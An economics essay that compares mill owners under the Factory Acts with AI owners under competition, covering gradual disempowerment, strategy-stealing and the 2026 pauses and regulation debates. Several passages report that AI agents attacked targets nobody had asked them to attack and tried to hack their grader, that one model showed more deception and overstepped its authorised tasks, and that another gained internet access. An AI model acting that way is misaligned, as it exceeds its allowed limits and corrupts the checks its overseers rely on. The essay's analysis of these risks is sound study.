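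The threat of newcomers also limits a monopolist's freedom. Suppose she can make an article for 9d with a twelve-hour day, and a newcomer could sell it for 10d, including an ordinary profit. She can keep newcomers out by charging just under 10d. If cutting the day to ten hours raises her cost to 9½d, she can still afford it, but if it raises her cost to 10½d, a newcomer can undersell her. A manager who chooses the quiet life and puts off closing old plants runs the same risk, because costs may rise until a newcomer finds it worth starting a business.

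A law protects the mill owner better, because a newcomer to her trade has to keep the same hours. But it covers only the trades and aims that Parliament has chosen. Bleaching and dyeing came under the Factory Acts in 1860, lace in 1861, and the potteries only after the inquiry to which Wedgwood and the others had appealed. No act required her rivals to give to a hospital, so she would have had to pay for that out of whatever profit she could make while competing with them.

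## Can the owners of AI keep their own goals under competition?

Suppose the mill owner replaces her spinners with AI systems that run the machines, buy the cotton and sell the yarn, all exactly as she asks. She still has to sell her yarn at the going price, and her rival's AI is just as obedient. A ten-hour limit on the working day no longer matters, because the AI systems don't get tired, but she may have other costly aims, such as having people check the AI's decisions or keeping some of her old spinners in work.

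Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it does what people want. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Even if someone learns how, competition between owners may still determine what AI systems do.

### Obedient machines in a competitive market

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. In its account, economies serve people mainly because they can't run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A worker can buy coffee because somebody needs her work, and others grow and ship the coffee because she can pay for it. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, and producers have less reason to care what those workers want.

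Owners come under pressure too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supplies, so a company that insists on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. AI can also work without rest, and a firm can copy it for the price of computing. They conclude that people who give in to these pressures will eventually displace those who resist.

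Suppose the mill owner pays twenty people £50 a year each to check her AI's purchases. She can afford the £1,000 while the mill makes £1,500 a year before paying them. If a rival without checkers cuts his price and her £1,500 falls to £800, she has to dismiss some checkers or lose money. The checkers may also take a day to approve a purchase the AI could make in a second, and by then someone else has bought the cheap cotton.

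An owner can lose influence this way while growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people still receive income from their capital, but AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. The mill owner's AI is still doing what she asked, which was to keep the mill in business, and each time it has turned out to be better at that than she is.

Here too, competition displaces an owner's aim only if the aim is expensive to pursue and owners have little slack. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect oversight to become expensive, but they don't estimate how expensive, or how soon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A law or a technical obstacle could interrupt it.

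In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the media scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff draw on Marx to describe AI as the latest product of capital's long drive to replace workers with machines. They think AI could become a general condition of production, like electricity, that every firm has to use. If only labour creates value, as Marx held, a fully automated economy should have no surplus value and therefore no profit. *Inhuman Power* argues that a machine with general intelligence could replace the worker as a source of surplus value, so that capitalism could continue without human workers, and perhaps without human beings.

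That conclusion depends on Marx's theory of value, but the competitive pressure on owners doesn't. Automation removes the vertical relation between owner and worker that Mau described, but leaves the horizontal relation between rival owners unchanged.

### Copying the winning strategy

In some games, the player who moves second can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy himself. Mathematicians call this argument strategy-stealing. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and AI with different aims.

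If people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent, the people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, each group can have its own aligned AI do the same, so people should expect to keep about 99 per cent. Christiano assumes that people can always copy the AI's strategy in a way that gives them *flexible influence*, meaning money, security or anything else they can later use for whatever they want.

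Christiano was worried about unaligned AI, but by the same reasoning, an owner with unusual goals could keep them while competing with other owners. The mill owner who gave part of her profit to a hospital every year had half as much as her rival after 25 years. If she had reinvested everything, as he did, they would each have had £108,000. She could then have given the hospital £54,000, instead of the £19,000 it got from her yearly gifts, and had as much left as if she had given every year.

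So she keeps her goal, and she keeps her share of the wealth until she gives. But for 25 years nobody could tell her from an owner who cares only about growth, and the patients have had to wait. Postponing also works only for an aim like the hospital, which she can pay for at any time. If she wants people to check the AI's decisions this year, she can't hire them in 2051 instead.

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. The first is that alignment may prove too hard. Another is that people are fragile, so an AI can threaten to kill them, and they may have no equally effective threat to make in return. Other people's machines can also change a person's values. And people who care less about the distant future end up with a smaller share of influence over it, much as impatient owners do in Blume and Easley's theorem. In the comments on the post, Christiano adds that people may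 hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected there that owners make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. An owner may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too complicated for her to understand. Christiano replied that the owner needn't direct the details. She can tell her AI to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai thought this blurred the difference between the narrow instructions that make an AI safe and the broad ones that make it competitive, and he suspected Christiano of relying on whichever suited the argument.

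Christiano and Kulveit disagree about something close to this. Both expect an owner to delegate many decisions to her AI. She loses little by this if she can take the decisions back when she wants to. But if she no longer understands the business, or if taking back control would ruin it, her AI's obedience doesn't help her much. Wei Dai pointed out that copying the best strategy may not get people what they want if time matters.

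### Who owns what when machines do the work

Christiano's argument is about how owners keep their shares, and economists have also asked what happens to those shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless governments stop it. Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past, but Trammell and Patel argue that he could be right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

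In an ordinary economy, an owner who keeps adding looms eventually runs short of weavers. Wages rise, the last looms stand idle, and the return on capital falls. If every new loom comes with a machine that can tend it, the return need not fall. Large fortunes can then keep compounding, while people without capital no longer have wages to save from. Small savers may also be shut out of the best investments if the fastest-growing companies stay private. Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital. It would apply worldwide, because owners could move their capital out of any country that acted alone.

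High returns make the mill owner less likely to be ruined as her share shrinks. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic power can be used to influence laws and public opinion, so a rival who owns nearly everything could change the rules she depends on.

Critics have questioned the essay's assumptions. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, expects people to go on wanting things from other people, which would keep some human work valuable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the essay assumes people will stay in control of AI and keep their property. If AI does what its owners ask, his objection about control no longer applies, but a government or a better-armed owner could still take other owners' property.

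### What the AI companies did in 2026

The leading AI companies already compete hard, and some of their leaders say they would prefer to go more slowly. These leaders are managers with shares rather than sole owners. What they say about their motives also serves their companies, so it is weaker evidence than what the companies gave up.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. This is Marx's argument, applied by Kaplan to his own company. Of the year's events, this one best fits the claim that competition compels owners, but a company that simply wanted to grow could have given the same reason.

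OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, slowed down twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, gives two reasons for the first slowdown: early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a direct competitor, but he adds that milder incidents had happened at his own company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and moved resources to safety.

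The second pause covered both training and evaluation and ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company has since introduced and says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

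These decisions show some room for choice. OpenAI stopped work while its rivals carried on, and it is still in business. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later company memo, reports that OpenAI describes the pause as having hurt it competitively. But eleven days is a short pause, and a successor to the shelved model came out in November. A selfish owner might also have shelved a model that deceives its users, because business customers wouldn't want it. The shelving is therefore consistent with both competitive pressure and free choice.

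OpenAI may have had slack for another reason. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it was short of computing power. A company with more demand than it can meet can delay more easily than one that is losing customers.

Anthropic's own delay is harder to interpret. On 30 November, two weeks after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and Amodei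 called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The two figures measure different things, since a company can lose six weeks of sales of its best product while its research hardly slows. If that happened here, Anthropic gave up sales for a small amount of safety, which suggests that it was willing to sacrifice some revenue, but not that it could withstand a large slowdown in its research.

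Responsible acts don't always cost money, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down, and they usually become much more interested in the practice. Here competition for staff spreads good conduct in the same way that competition for customers can spread bad conduct. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in order to race on safety too, and that this induces others to do both. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

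Many employees of AI companies seem to feel the pressure of competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those who stay and keep training them resemble the millhands who told Leonard Horner they would rather work ten hours. They have evidently not come to want what they are doing, though unlike the millhands they could easily find other work.

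### Asking for a law

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The four largest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He also said that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

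By the end of November he was asking Congress for binding rules on every frontier company, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The rules would also let the government block dangerous training. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying, much as the Staffordshire potters had told Parliament, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

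Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days under a law that binds every company. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one by about two weeks if a company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's wait shows that it has some freedom to act alone. Fear of rivals could explain why its wait is shorter than the one proposed for everyone, but a company might also start small because the method is new.

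David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that big companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If the assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $40 million. Howard Marvel made the same kind of argument about the steam-powered mills.

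Sacks also says the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Most of those models should be exempt, because Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies and models. But a new company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay to comply, which would benefit the companies already there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The request for a law could therefore come from an owner trapped by competition or from one who wants to protect a lead.

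In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thinks liability for harm should discipline them instead of a system of official approval. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was becoming a panic. The pauses of 2026 give him some support because companies were able to stop for eleven days or six weeks, though this doesn't show that a company could stop for a year. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it can't ensure safety by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives "do not line up".

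Others hold Anthropic responsible for racing at all. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the decision in February. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Whether their charge is true doesn't depend on why Anthropic races. But if competition forces it to race, a change of leadership would make little difference.

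Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. An American law could relieve American companies of the pressure to compete with one another but still leave them all facing the same foreign rivals.

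The companies' response to such a law would still reveal something about their motives. As with a law on the ten-hour day, only companies that have come to want the race for its own sake should look for loopholes, and they might blame China for doing so too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation may have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.
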